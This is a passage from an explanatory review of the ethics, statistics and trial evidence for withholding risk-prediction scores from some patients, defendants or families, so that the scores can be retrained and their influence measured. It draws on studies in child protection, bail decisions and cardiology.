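| Everyone gets a score | 20 | 700 | 720 |
| 100 women go without in each period | 78 | 78 | 156 |

The holdout set leads to 58 extra cases in the first period and prevents 622 in the second. The hospital could avoid both the 58 and the 622 cases by never retraining the score, but only if the risks stayed the same. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in that case, keeping the old score is better than using a holdout set.

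Alternatives to withholding a score are often unavailable. An analyst who knew exactly which treatments the score had prompted could correct for them, but hospitals seldom record why a doctor acted. When researchers updated a Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions, they gave each patient the higher of the old score and the refitted one. This avoids false reassurance but tends to overstate risk, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it unworkable over many updates.

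### Choosing who goes without

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) judge holdout sets by four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (acting for people's good), non-maleficence (not harming them), autonomy and justice. They compare three ways of choosing the patients who go without a score: picking individuals at random, picking whole hospitals or areas at random, and asking for volunteers.

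| Principle | Random individuals | Random hospitals or areas | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Some patients lose a useful score, but the updated model is accurate for everyone | Doctors can use everything available at their hospital, but outcomes may differ between areas | Patients accept the loss knowingly, but the updated model is probably less accurate |
| Non-maleficence | Acceptable only if going without does little harm | The same | The same, because consent does not excuse serious harm |
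| Autonomy | Patients have no say in whether a model informs their care | The same, although everyone in a hospital has the same say | Patients choose, and can change their minds |
| Justice | Every group has the same chance of going without | The burden may fall on disadvantaged areas | Groups that volunteer more bear more of the risk, and the model serves the others less well |

Patients in a holdout set can still have any treatment, and their doctors still assess them as usual. In Britain, doctors do not need a patient's consent to consult a risk model, and researchers do not always need it to train one on medical records. But Chislett and colleagues think that hiding a score may require consent, because it benefits other patients rather than the patient whose score is hidden. Asking for consent would probably make the holdout set unrepresentative, because people who agree tend to differ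 from those who refuse. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a hospital system can make a case for withholding scores without consent if the predicted outcome threatens no immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a vulnerable state.

The Scottish admissions score, SPARRA, meets these conditions. It estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission within a year, and family doctors consider it alongside many other factors, so any harm from withholding it would be small and delayed. The Epic Sepsis Model does not qualify. It recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the risk is high. Chislett and colleagues say that withholding these alerts would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent.

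That verdict assumes the alerts work. If they mostly distract staff with false alarms, patients would be safer without them, and a hospital that refuses on principle to compare care with and without them would not find out. Chislett and colleagues recognise that the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous it is to receive a wrong one, so the cases for and against a holdout set tend to grow stronger together.

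### Whether withholding needs consent

The argument for not asking for consent is stronger for retraining than for measurement. A retrained model will serve all patients, so its training data should represent all of them. Someone who wants to measure the effect of showing predictions can ask for consent and then randomize among those who agree. The two arms will contain the same kind of people, so the comparison will be fair, although the result may not apply to people who refused. Chislett and colleagues reject a different design, which compares people who volunteered to go without scores with people who did not.

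Letting people opt out may also bias the result less than asking them to opt in. Suppose that 10% of patients opt out, and that 40% of them would have fallen, compared with 30% of the others. The hospital would then measure a fall rate of 30%, when the rate for all patients is 31%. If only 10% of patients agreed to take part, a similar difference could bias the result much more.

Chislett and colleagues also argue that a holdout set usually lacks *equipoise*, the uncertainty among experts about which option is better that makes it acceptable to randomize patients in a drug trial. They reason that the score has either proved helpful, in which case withholding it is a loss, or proved useless, in which case there is no reason to use it. In their view, equipoise could exist only when a model is first introduced, before anyone has established whether it works.

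Equipoise, or uncertainty about whether the forecasts help, can last for years, since an organization may adopt a model for its accuracy and never test its effect on outcomes. It can also return after a major update or a change in the treatments available. A hospital that does not know whether its forecasts prevent falls has the same justification for randomizing as a drug trial. It loses this justification once the results are clear. If it keeps withholding forecasts to collect retraining data, it is asking some patients to accept a known disadvantage for the sake of others.

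For a low-risk score such as SPARRA, randomly withholding the score without patients' consent seems defensible, particularly if the hospital announces the policy and lets people opt out. The case for skipping consent is weak in a measurement experiment where researchers could ask people first. Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding without consent may damage trust in the health service, and they call for more research on what patients and doctors think.

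### The holdout size that minimizes harm

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate how many people to hold out for retraining. If a population of N people includes a holdout set of n, the expected total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the cost per person with a score trained on n people. The cost might be the number of cases of a disease. A larger holdout set leaves more people without a score but improves the score for everyone else.

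Suppose each person without a score adds 0.01 cases compared with perfect prediction, and each person with a score adds 1/n cases because the score is imperfect. In a population of 10,000, the extra cases would be:

| People held out | Extra cases among them | Extra cases among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 5.7 | 20.7 |

If k₂(n) = c/n, the best size for the holdout set is √(cN/k₁), which is 1,000 here. Holding out 500 too few is worse than holding out 500 too many, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise erring on the large side. In a population 100 times as large, the best holdout set is ten times as large, so each person is a tenth as likely to be in it.

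They also prove how the total cost grows with the population size, N. If the organisation retrains at fixed intervals, risks drift between updates and the resulting error affects everyone, so the cost grows in proportion to N. To reduce this growth to N^(2/3), the organisation must also update more often as the population grows. With eight times as many people, it would update twice as often and hold out twice as many people each time, and the total cost would be four times as high. If it never retrains, or retrains on patients whose care the score has influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to N.

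The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that the score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm from a score is proportional to its squared error. If the model is too simple to capture the true risks, some error remains however many people the organisation holds out, and the total harm again grows in proportion to N. The proof also assumes that care without a score doesn't depend on how many people go without one, which would be false if nurses learned from other patients' forecasts. The calculation also assumes that harm to one person can be weighed against benefits to others, so there is no best holdout size if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

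Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to ASPRE, a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia early in pregnancy. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, their main estimate of the best holdout size was 12,684, with a 90% interval from 10,811 to 14,556. Their summary rounds this to about 10,000. They did not have the original patient data, so they used artificial data designed to resemble it to estimate how the score improves with more training. The predicted risk was 2.354% for women in the holdout set and 2.034% for the others, or about 40 extra cases in the holdout set.

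Most of that gap probably reflects different rates of pre-eclampsia in the two sources rather than a benefit of the score. The higher figure comes from a study in which 2.7% of women developed the condition, and the lower one from data in which 2.5% did. This difference accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.32 percentage points. The remaining 0.09 points would mean about 11 extra cases instead of 40. Going without a score would then do less harm than the calculation assumes, so the best holdout set would be larger.

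A woman who does not know which group she will be in might accept the arrangement. By the published figures, her overall risk is 2.044%, lower than the 2.354% she would face if nobody had a score. Her chance of being held out depends on when she becomes pregnant, though. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend choosing the holdout set late in the five years so that the data are fresh, and a set of 12,684 is about 16% of a single year's pregnancies. Women who become pregnant earlier would not be held out.

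These sizes are meant for safe retraining and should not guide an experiment that measures influence. Comparing 12,684 held-out women with all the others would have only about a 65% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 points, and about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.09 points. At the college, by contrast, a few hundred students are enough to measure a ten-point effect of its advice but may be far too few to train a new model.

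### Public dislike of experiments

Even an experiment that satisfies an ethics committee may anger the public. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about someone's decision to introduce one policy, introduce another, or run an experiment comparing the two, then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

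In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. Participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the list on doctors' badges and 4.35 to displaying it on posters, but only 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other. In another scenario, about retirement plans, 19% of participants objected to each policy and 37% objected to an experiment comparing them. Healthcare workers reacted much like everyone else.

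None of the stories mentioned consent. Meyer and colleagues analysed people's comments in four experiments. Of those who read about a test, 18% complained that the people affected had not consented or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. Yet a policy imposed on everyone also affects people who never agreed to it.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, serving everyone a dessert with one of these ingredients draws objections from 30%. An experiment that randomly assigns people one dessert or the other draws objections from 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. The retirement figures fit the same pattern, since up to 39% of people might object to at least one of the two policies.

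Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how often the same person would dislike both policies. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiment scored 3.48 on average and each person's less acceptable policy scored 3.44. They thought the scenarios about the safety list and choosing between drugs had other flaws. In *Critical condition* (2020), the same three researchers asked people to judge company policies and experiments testing them, and found that people accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it.

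In Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Meyer's group asked the same people about the policies and the experiment, and still found some who approved of both policies but not of testing them. Mazar and colleagues later repeated an earlier study and reproduced the original effect, but did not find it in six altered versions. They concluded that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the altered versions changed several features of the scenarios, including how many hospitals people judged and what they rated.

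The best-known public dispute concerns a 2014 study by Facebook and Cornell researchers. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, the researchers randomly assigned about 700,000 users to a week of slightly more positive language in their news feeds, slightly more negative language, or no change, to see whether their own posts would change. Critics objected that users had not agreed to research on their emotions, and the journal later printed a statement of concern about consent and the chance to opt out.

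Meyer and colleagues see the outcry over Facebook's experiment as part of the pattern they studied, because people seldom give meaningful consent to a company's ordinary choices either. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to what Facebook did to its users, and would also have objected if it had done the same to everyone. The experiment altered what people saw in order to affect them, so it is more like altering predictions than withholding them.

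On either view, an experiment is likely to cause anger if one of its arms would be unacceptable as a policy for everyone. Before withholding forecasts, a hospital should ask whether patients would accept having no forecasts at all. They probably would if the model is new, since they had none the month before. Losing a familiar service is harder to accept. In a survey of 1,067 people about paying for medicines, *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* found more support for rationing when it was described as withholding a treatment than as withdrawing one. This is another reason to run the experiment before everyone has the predictions.

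### Designs that reduce the burden

Delaying a prediction does less harm to each person than never giving it, but does not necessarily reduce the total harm. Suppose 20% of patients without a forecast have an emergency admission within a year, and showing the forecast cuts this to 16%. A trial needs about 1,440 patients per arm to detect the difference, and the withheld arm has about 58 extra admissions. If the hospital instead releases the hidden forecasts after three months, the admission rates over that period are roughly 5% and 4%. Detecting that difference takes about 6,740 patients per arm and results in about 67 extra admissions, because the added risk to each patient falls to a quarter while the number of patients exposed to it rises nearly fivefold. Delay does not help with urgent warnings such as sepsis alerts, which are useless a day late.

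In a staged roll-out, or *stepped-wedge* trial, groups of clinics receive the model one after another in random order until all have it. Chislett and colleagues mention such a trial in Wales, which tested a model that predicts emergency admissions. If the first of four groups starts in the second quarter and the others follow one quarter at a time, half of all clinic-quarters over the first five quarters are without the model, the same share as in an equal split. The design is easiest to defend when the organisation could not have installed the model everywhere at once anyway. Because the share of clinics with the model rises steadily, the analyst has to separate the model's effect from other changes over time. Once every clinic has the model, no comparison group remains to measure long-term effects.

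Excluding urgent cases limits the worst harm. A hospital could always show forecasts above 80% and randomize only the rest, as long as it fixes the rule in advance and applies it to the recorded forecast before random assignment. The trial won't measure the effect of showing forecasts for the excluded patients, who may benefit most. Alternatively, the hospital can let a worried doctor unlock a hidden forecast. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts patients whose forecasts were unlocked in the withheld arm, so the measured effect will be smaller.

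The experimenter can also limit withholding to cases where the benefit of showing a prediction is in doubt. If doctors agree that patients with a forecast above 60% need extra care but disagree about those between 20% and 40%, the hospital can randomly withhold forecasts in the second group and show all the others. It would learn whether to show forecasts in the disputed cases, but not how much the whole system helps.

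A stopping rule ends the experiment early if one arm is clearly doing worse. To limit false alarms, experimenters often require much stronger evidence at an early check than at the end, such as a result that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. If the college checks halfway, with about 193 students in each arm, the difference must be at least 17 percentage points. When the true effect is ten points, the check stops the experiment about one time in ten. The rule protects students from a very large harm but seldom shortens an experiment when the harm is moderate. When it does, the experiment overestimates the effect, because only an unusually large difference could have triggered the rule.

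*Adaptive allocation* changes the share of predictions shown as results come in, so that fewer people end up in the arm that seems worse. This can mislead an analyst if outcomes also change over time. Suppose the college's advice has no effect, but students who enrol later in the year are less likely to finish:

| Period | Shown | Withheld | Completion rate in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 500 | 500 | 60% |
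| Second half | 900 | 100 | 40% |

Over the whole year, 47% of students in the shown arm complete the course and 57% in the withheld arm, so the advice seems to do harm. Comparing the arms within each half of the year removes this error. The design withholds advice from 600 students instead of 1,000, but if the two halves count equally, the standard error is about 37% larger than with equal arms throughout. If the first few students who see the advice do badly by chance, the software shows it to fewer people, and those early results then weigh too heavily in that arm's average. To correct for this, the analyst needs a record of the probability with which the software assigned each student. Adaptive allocation doesn't help when outcomes arrive too late to guide the next assignments.

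### How consent notices affect the results

People who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. Suppose 30% of patients normally fall without a forecast and 10% fall with one. If the hospital tells nurses that it is counting falls, they may watch everyone more closely, so that only 20% of patients fall when forecasts are withheld, while the rate stays near 10% when forecasts are shown. The experiment would then measure about half the usual effect, even though every nurse received the same notice.

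*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a design that can measure such reactions. In an experiment on fact-checking, researchers sent some state legislators a letter about the risks of being caught making false statements. Others received a letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third group received nothing. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of knowing about the study. A hospital could likewise leave some randomly chosen wards without a notice, but it would be experimenting on them without their knowledge.

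A short notice may be enough to satisfy most people. For *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials*, researchers asked 200 kidney patients whether they would want their clinic to join a hypothetical trial of blood pressure treatment. Of these, 84% were willing if each patient had to opt in, 82% if patients could opt out, 81% if the clinic only notified them, and 66% if it told them nothing. They found notice with a chance to opt out about as acceptable as individual consent, and it usually produces a more representative group of participants.

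The notice should come before the random draw. If the hospital asks for consent only afterwards and people can tell which arm they are in, those in the withheld arm have more reason to refuse, and the two arms will no longer be comparable. When advance notice would spoil the result, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to participants at the end, although by then it is too late for them to refuse.

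What patients are told also has to match the purpose of withholding the score. A summary of a talk by Meyer from the NIH Collaboratory, an American programme on trials in ordinary care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking them to help find out. A hospital can honestly say this if it is testing an unproven model. But if it believes its score works and is withholding it only to collect data for retraining, that statement would be dishonest, and the hospital should instead say that some patients will go without a useful score so that later patients get an accurate one.

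## Trials that hid risk scores from doctors, judges and social workers

Researchers have run many trials that show professionals a risk score in some cases and hide it in others. Most of the trials tested whether the score improves decisions or protects people, so they compared investigations, bail orders or deaths between the two groups. Researchers less often report whether showing the score changed the event it predicts, and they rarely compare the score's accuracy between the groups.

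### Child protection in Colorado

The trial by Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to investigate the family, and does so in about 30% of cases. An algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 48%. The algorithm used the family's past contact with the agency but not the new allegation.

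The trial included 4,681 children. It randomized households, and each household stayed in the same arm if someone reported it again. Workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. In the withheld arm, the same screen showed no score, and workers knew that a random draw determined this.

The main outcome, an index of harm based on six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the arm where risk scores were shown (p = 0.046, 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to just below zero).

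| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child, score withheld | Change when the score was shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

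All six rates fell, but none of the changes is significant at the 5% level by itself. Grimon and Mills had registered these outcomes before the trial, but not a method of combining them. Four other ways of combining them gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. In the strongest result, showing the score made a child 60% less likely to be among the 1% with the most harm (p = 0.004), but Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance either. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, though a second trial could easily find a much smaller benefit.

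The workers shifted their investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They did not simply follow the score, since they investigated no more high-scoring families than before, and no more families overall. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to what had changed in a family since earlier reports. Among low-scoring children, the agency investigated Black children far more often than others when the score was hidden, but about equally often when it was visible. The study included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

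### Did the score cause the removals it predicted?

The score predicts removal from home, so its performative effect is its effect on removals. The agency removed 3.5% of the children whose scores were withheld. Showing the score raised this rate by an estimated 0.27 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.73. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +1.7 points, so showing the score may have reduced removals by up to about a third or increased them by up to about half.

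The design also limited how much the score could affect removals. The teams that chose which families to investigate could see it, but the investigators who later recommended whether to remove a child could not. About 3% of investigated children enter foster care within 90 days. At that rate, even if the score had led workers to investigate ten more children in every hundred, only about 0.3 more per hundred would have been removed, too few for the trial to detect. An agency that showed the score to its investigators might see a much larger effect.

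Grimon and Mills checked the score's accuracy only in the withheld arm, where it could not have influenced anyone. In that arm, children with higher scores were removed from home more often, had more harm recorded by hospitals and received higher risk ratings from investigators, which is good evidence that the score was predictive. Grimon and Mills also tested whether showing the score made the agency intervene more with high-scoring children, including by removing them. They found no increase, so there is no sign that the score was self-fulfilling, but the small number of removals makes this a weak test.

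The score may have been self-defeating for hospital harm. The reduction in harm appeared largest among children in the top fifth of scores, who were at greatest risk. If so, the score would predict harm less well in the arm where workers saw it, because they had used it successfully.

### What randomizing by team and day would have changed

Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) tested a similar score at another child protection agency, but randomized its visibility by team and day. A family could therefore have a hidden score in March and a visible one in April. Grimon and Mills report that the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. It lacked the statistical power to detect effects on the children's later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of how it was randomized.

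Repeated reports are common in child protection. Children in the Colorado trial had an average of 2.2 reports during the study. Suppose the random draw shows scores on half of all team-days, and a child is reported three times. If the first score is hidden, workers still have a 75% chance of seeing at least one of the next two. Grouping children by whether their first score was visible would therefore compare 100% exposure with 75%. If seeing one score is enough to produce the full effect, the measured difference would shrink to a quarter of its true size, and detecting it would take 16 times as many children.

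Randomizing by team and day is enough to measure immediate outcomes, such as the length of a discussion or the decision to investigate. To measure effects on injuries or removals months later, each household has to stay in the same arm throughout.

### A bail score in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit. The PSA gives separate scores for the risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with other information into a recommendation.

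Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see or influence them, so this was almost as good as a random draw. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests and followed each for a year. Their counts give these results:

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
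|---|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to +4.3) |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to +4.6) |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to +3.2) |

Showing the score did not detectably change any of the events it predicts, or how often the judge required cash bail. Showing the score may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but the evidence is weak, and only 400 of the arrests were of women.

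The judge had not ignored the score, however. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, break down the judge's decisions by what the PSA recommended:

| PSA recommendation | Required cash bail, score hidden | Required cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when it was hidden and in about 76% when it was visible, an increase of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. When the recommendation was visible, the judge was stricter with one group and more lenient with the other, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

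Even a clear change in decisions may have little effect on crime. If cash bail lowers a person's chance of committing a new crime by ten percentage points, requiring it from eight more people in every hundred would prevent 0.8 crimes per hundred people. Detecting a change that small would take about 55,000 people per arm. The trial could therefore show that the score affected the judge's decisions, but not whether it affected the crimes it predicted.

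### Measuring the accuracy of the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the judges' decisions, not of the score, between the arms. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone on a signature and that person then commits a crime, or if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime if released on a signature. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, because the person was not released on a signature.

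Randomization solves this problem for the difference between the arms. The share of people who required cash bail unnecessarily equals

P(would commit no crime if released) − P(released and commits no crime).

The first term is the same in both arms apart from chance, so it cancels when we subtract one arm's error rate from the other's. The analyst only needs outcomes for the people the judge released. Imai and colleagues' counts of new crimes give a judge's error rate that is 1.7 percentage points lower when the score is visible, plus or minus about seven points.

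Ben-Michael and colleagues used a later version of the data, adjusted for the characteristics of each case, and found no significant improvement in any of the three outcomes. In the later data, 18% of people missed a court date, compared with 29% in the earlier version, so anyone who reanalyses that outcome should first find out why the records differ.

They also calculated how well the PSA would do if it made the decisions alone. The trial had no arm in which it did, so they could only calculate a range for each error rate. Even so, the PSA would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Its recommendations were too harsh on average, which may explain why following them more closely did not help.

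Imai and colleagues found no sign of spillover from one hearing day to the next (p = 0.71), but their test had little power. It had an 80% chance of detecting spillover only if showing all the scores instead of none multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

### Comparing the score's accuracy in Utah

A larger trial of the PSA covered four counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from it. The trial randomized defendants, who stayed in the same arm if the police arrested them again. Judges made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, so the PSA was one of the few things they saw.

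Judges in Utah were harsher than the PSA recommended. Showing them the PSA raised the share of defendants released without cash bail by 5.3 points (±1.6), from 18.3% to 23.6%. The effect on decisions was much clearer than in Wisconsin.

Imai and colleagues report how many defendants were arrested again within two years for each combination of recommendation and decision. They do not use these figures to compare the PSA's accuracy between the arms, but the figures make a simple comparison possible. If every defendant whom the judge did not release is counted as having received cash bail, the new-arrest rates are:

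| PSA recommendation | Arrested again, score hidden | Arrested again, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bail | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Bail or detention | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Difference | 9.1 points | 8.7 points |

The PSA distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk defendants about equally well whether or not judges saw the score. The difference between the two groups was 0.4 points smaller when judges saw it, give or take about 3.3 points. If the PSA's success had come mostly from its influence on judges, the difference would have been much smaller when the score was hidden. This comparison uses only the yes-or-no recommendation, so it could miss an effect at particular values of the underlying scores.

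Showing the PSA may have slightly increased new arrests overall, from 16.3% to 17.1%, but the interval for the difference is −0.6 to +2.3 points. More releases would probably raise the figure a little, since people in jail cannot be arrested for a new crime.

*Triage Score* mainly examines whether the judges' decisions improved. A risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will commit a new crime if released, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change the outcome. Some defendants would commit a crime with or without bail, some would commit none in either case, some would offend only without bail, and others only because of it. A triage score accounts for what would happen under each decision and how much each result matters.

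Whether showing the PSA was an improvement depends on values as well as data. Judges who saw it released more people, so the case for showing it is stronger the worse one considers cash bail to be. The calculation also requires the researchers to know everything that influenced the judges' decisions. This is more plausible here than in most studies, because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the arresting officers' written accounts.

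The modest results in Wisconsin are fairly typical. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A warning that reduced deaths

A 2024 trial by Lin and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, showed the clearest change in a predicted event. An AI system used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to identify patients at high risk of death. The trial randomized 15,965 patients of 39 hospital physicians. In the group whose predictions were shown, the patient's physician received a report, and a warning if the risk was high.

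Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the shown arm died, compared with 4.3% in the withheld arm. If the arms were equal in size, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose death rate was 31% lower in the shown arm (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.90). The warnings therefore helped prevent some of the deaths they predicted. The same physicians treated patients in both arms, so the true benefit may be larger if they learned from the warnings to recognise high-risk patients without help.

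Such a success can lower a model's AUC. Suppose the system flags one patient in ten, and without warnings 20% of flagged patients and 2.6% of the others die. Its AUC is 0.69. If warnings reduce these rates to 14% and 2.5%, the AUC falls to 0.65 because flagged patients now die less often.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of a system that uses electrocardiograms to identify hospital patients whose hearts probably pump too little blood with each beat. Doctors can confirm this with an ultrasound scan of the heart. They ordered one at similar rates in both arms, for 17.1% of patients in the shown arm and 17.3% in the withheld arm. Death rates were also similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%. The warning was unlikely to affect deaths if it did not lead doctors to order more scans.

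### When a warning changes what doctors record

Some medical trials count diagnoses, which can rise just because a warning made doctors look harder. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarizes a trial in which Hill and colleagues used a model to find people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often goes unnoticed. The trial had 23,745 participants at six clinics in England, which offered testing to the high-risk people in the intervention arm.

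Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of high-risk people in the intervention arm and 4.93% in the control arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The rate was 9.41% among those who took the test, but this is less informative because people who accept a test may already have symptoms.

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can also lead to more diagnoses. Software sends them when a blood test suggests the injury has already begun, so they are not quite forecasts, but they do warn that the patient may get worse. Researchers have tested them in several randomized trials.

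In the first trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, Wilson and colleagues assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, the groups did not differ in kidney function, dialysis or deaths after seven days. Doctors in the alert group ordered no more specialist consultations or blood tests than those in the usual-care group, so they seem to have barely reacted to the alerts. A later analysis suggested that alerts might help older patients, women and those whose kidneys had worked well before the injury.

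Wilson and colleagues then ran a trial at six American hospitals. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that the results varied substantially between hospitals. The alerts may have harmed patients at some of them, which an average over all six would conceal. A hospital that wants to adopt such an alert should therefore test it locally instead of relying on results from elsewhere.

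*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Chinese trial with 2,208 patients that combined the alert with a set of recommended treatments. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injuries, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more recorded diagnoses, but not with fewer deaths.

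Comparing accuracy using recorded injuries would therefore favour the arm where scores were shown, unless patients in both arms had blood tests on the same fixed schedule.

### Advice on treating sepsis

Influence on decisions is much easier to study than influence on survival, because researchers can use written cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult sepsis cases. Each physician received one of three kinds of AI advice, and the software hid the advice in one randomly chosen case. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

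| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice had a significant effect compared with no advice, though a single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). Physicians who received a single recommendation did significantly better than those who were told which options to avoid.

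The AI's advice was often poor, but showing physicians a single recommendation did not make their decisions worse. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 27% of cases when they could see the recommendation and 8% when they could not. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment. Some wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. The accuracy of advice therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the person who reads it, even when that effect is large.

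The study provides no evidence about patients, since none received the treatments. The physicians spent a median of less than two minutes on each case and faced no consequences for mistakes. On a real ward, they would have more information and distractions, and could change the treatment as the patient responded.

### The pattern across the trials

Professionals usually changed their decisions somewhat when they saw a score, but seldom followed it automatically. Four of the trials measured the predicted event itself in a way that allows a direct comparison:

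| Trial | Who saw the score | Unit of randomization | Sample | Predicted event | Effect of showing the score, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Social workers who chose investigations | Household | 4,681 children | Removal from home | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.7) |
| Wisconsin | One judge | Case | 1,891 arrests | New crime | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| Utah | Judges | Defendant | 9,855 arrests | New arrest | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |
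| Electrocardiogram warnings | 39 physicians | Patient | 15,965 patients | Death | −0.7 (about −1.3 to −0.1) |

Of the four trials, only the electrocardiogram trial found a clear effect, and there showing the score made the predicted event less likely. None found that a score caused the event it predicted, but this is weak evidence against self-fulfilling predictions. The intervals for Colorado and Wisconsin are wide, and the trials tested scores under favourable conditions, with professionals who knew they could overrule them. In the most worrying examples, such as withdrawing life support because of a forecast of death, the prediction affects the outcome much more directly.

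The averages in the table also do not measure how much of each score's accuracy came from its influence, because opposite effects can cancel out, as in the online course example. To measure that, researchers would have to compare each score's accuracy between the trial arms, which the Utah figures make possible.

This would not require a new trial if researchers in an earlier one kept the predictions they withheld. In the Wisconsin trial, for example, court staff scored every case, and the data are public. An analyst could calculate the AUC for new crimes separately for the 943 cases with hidden scores and the 948 with visible ones.

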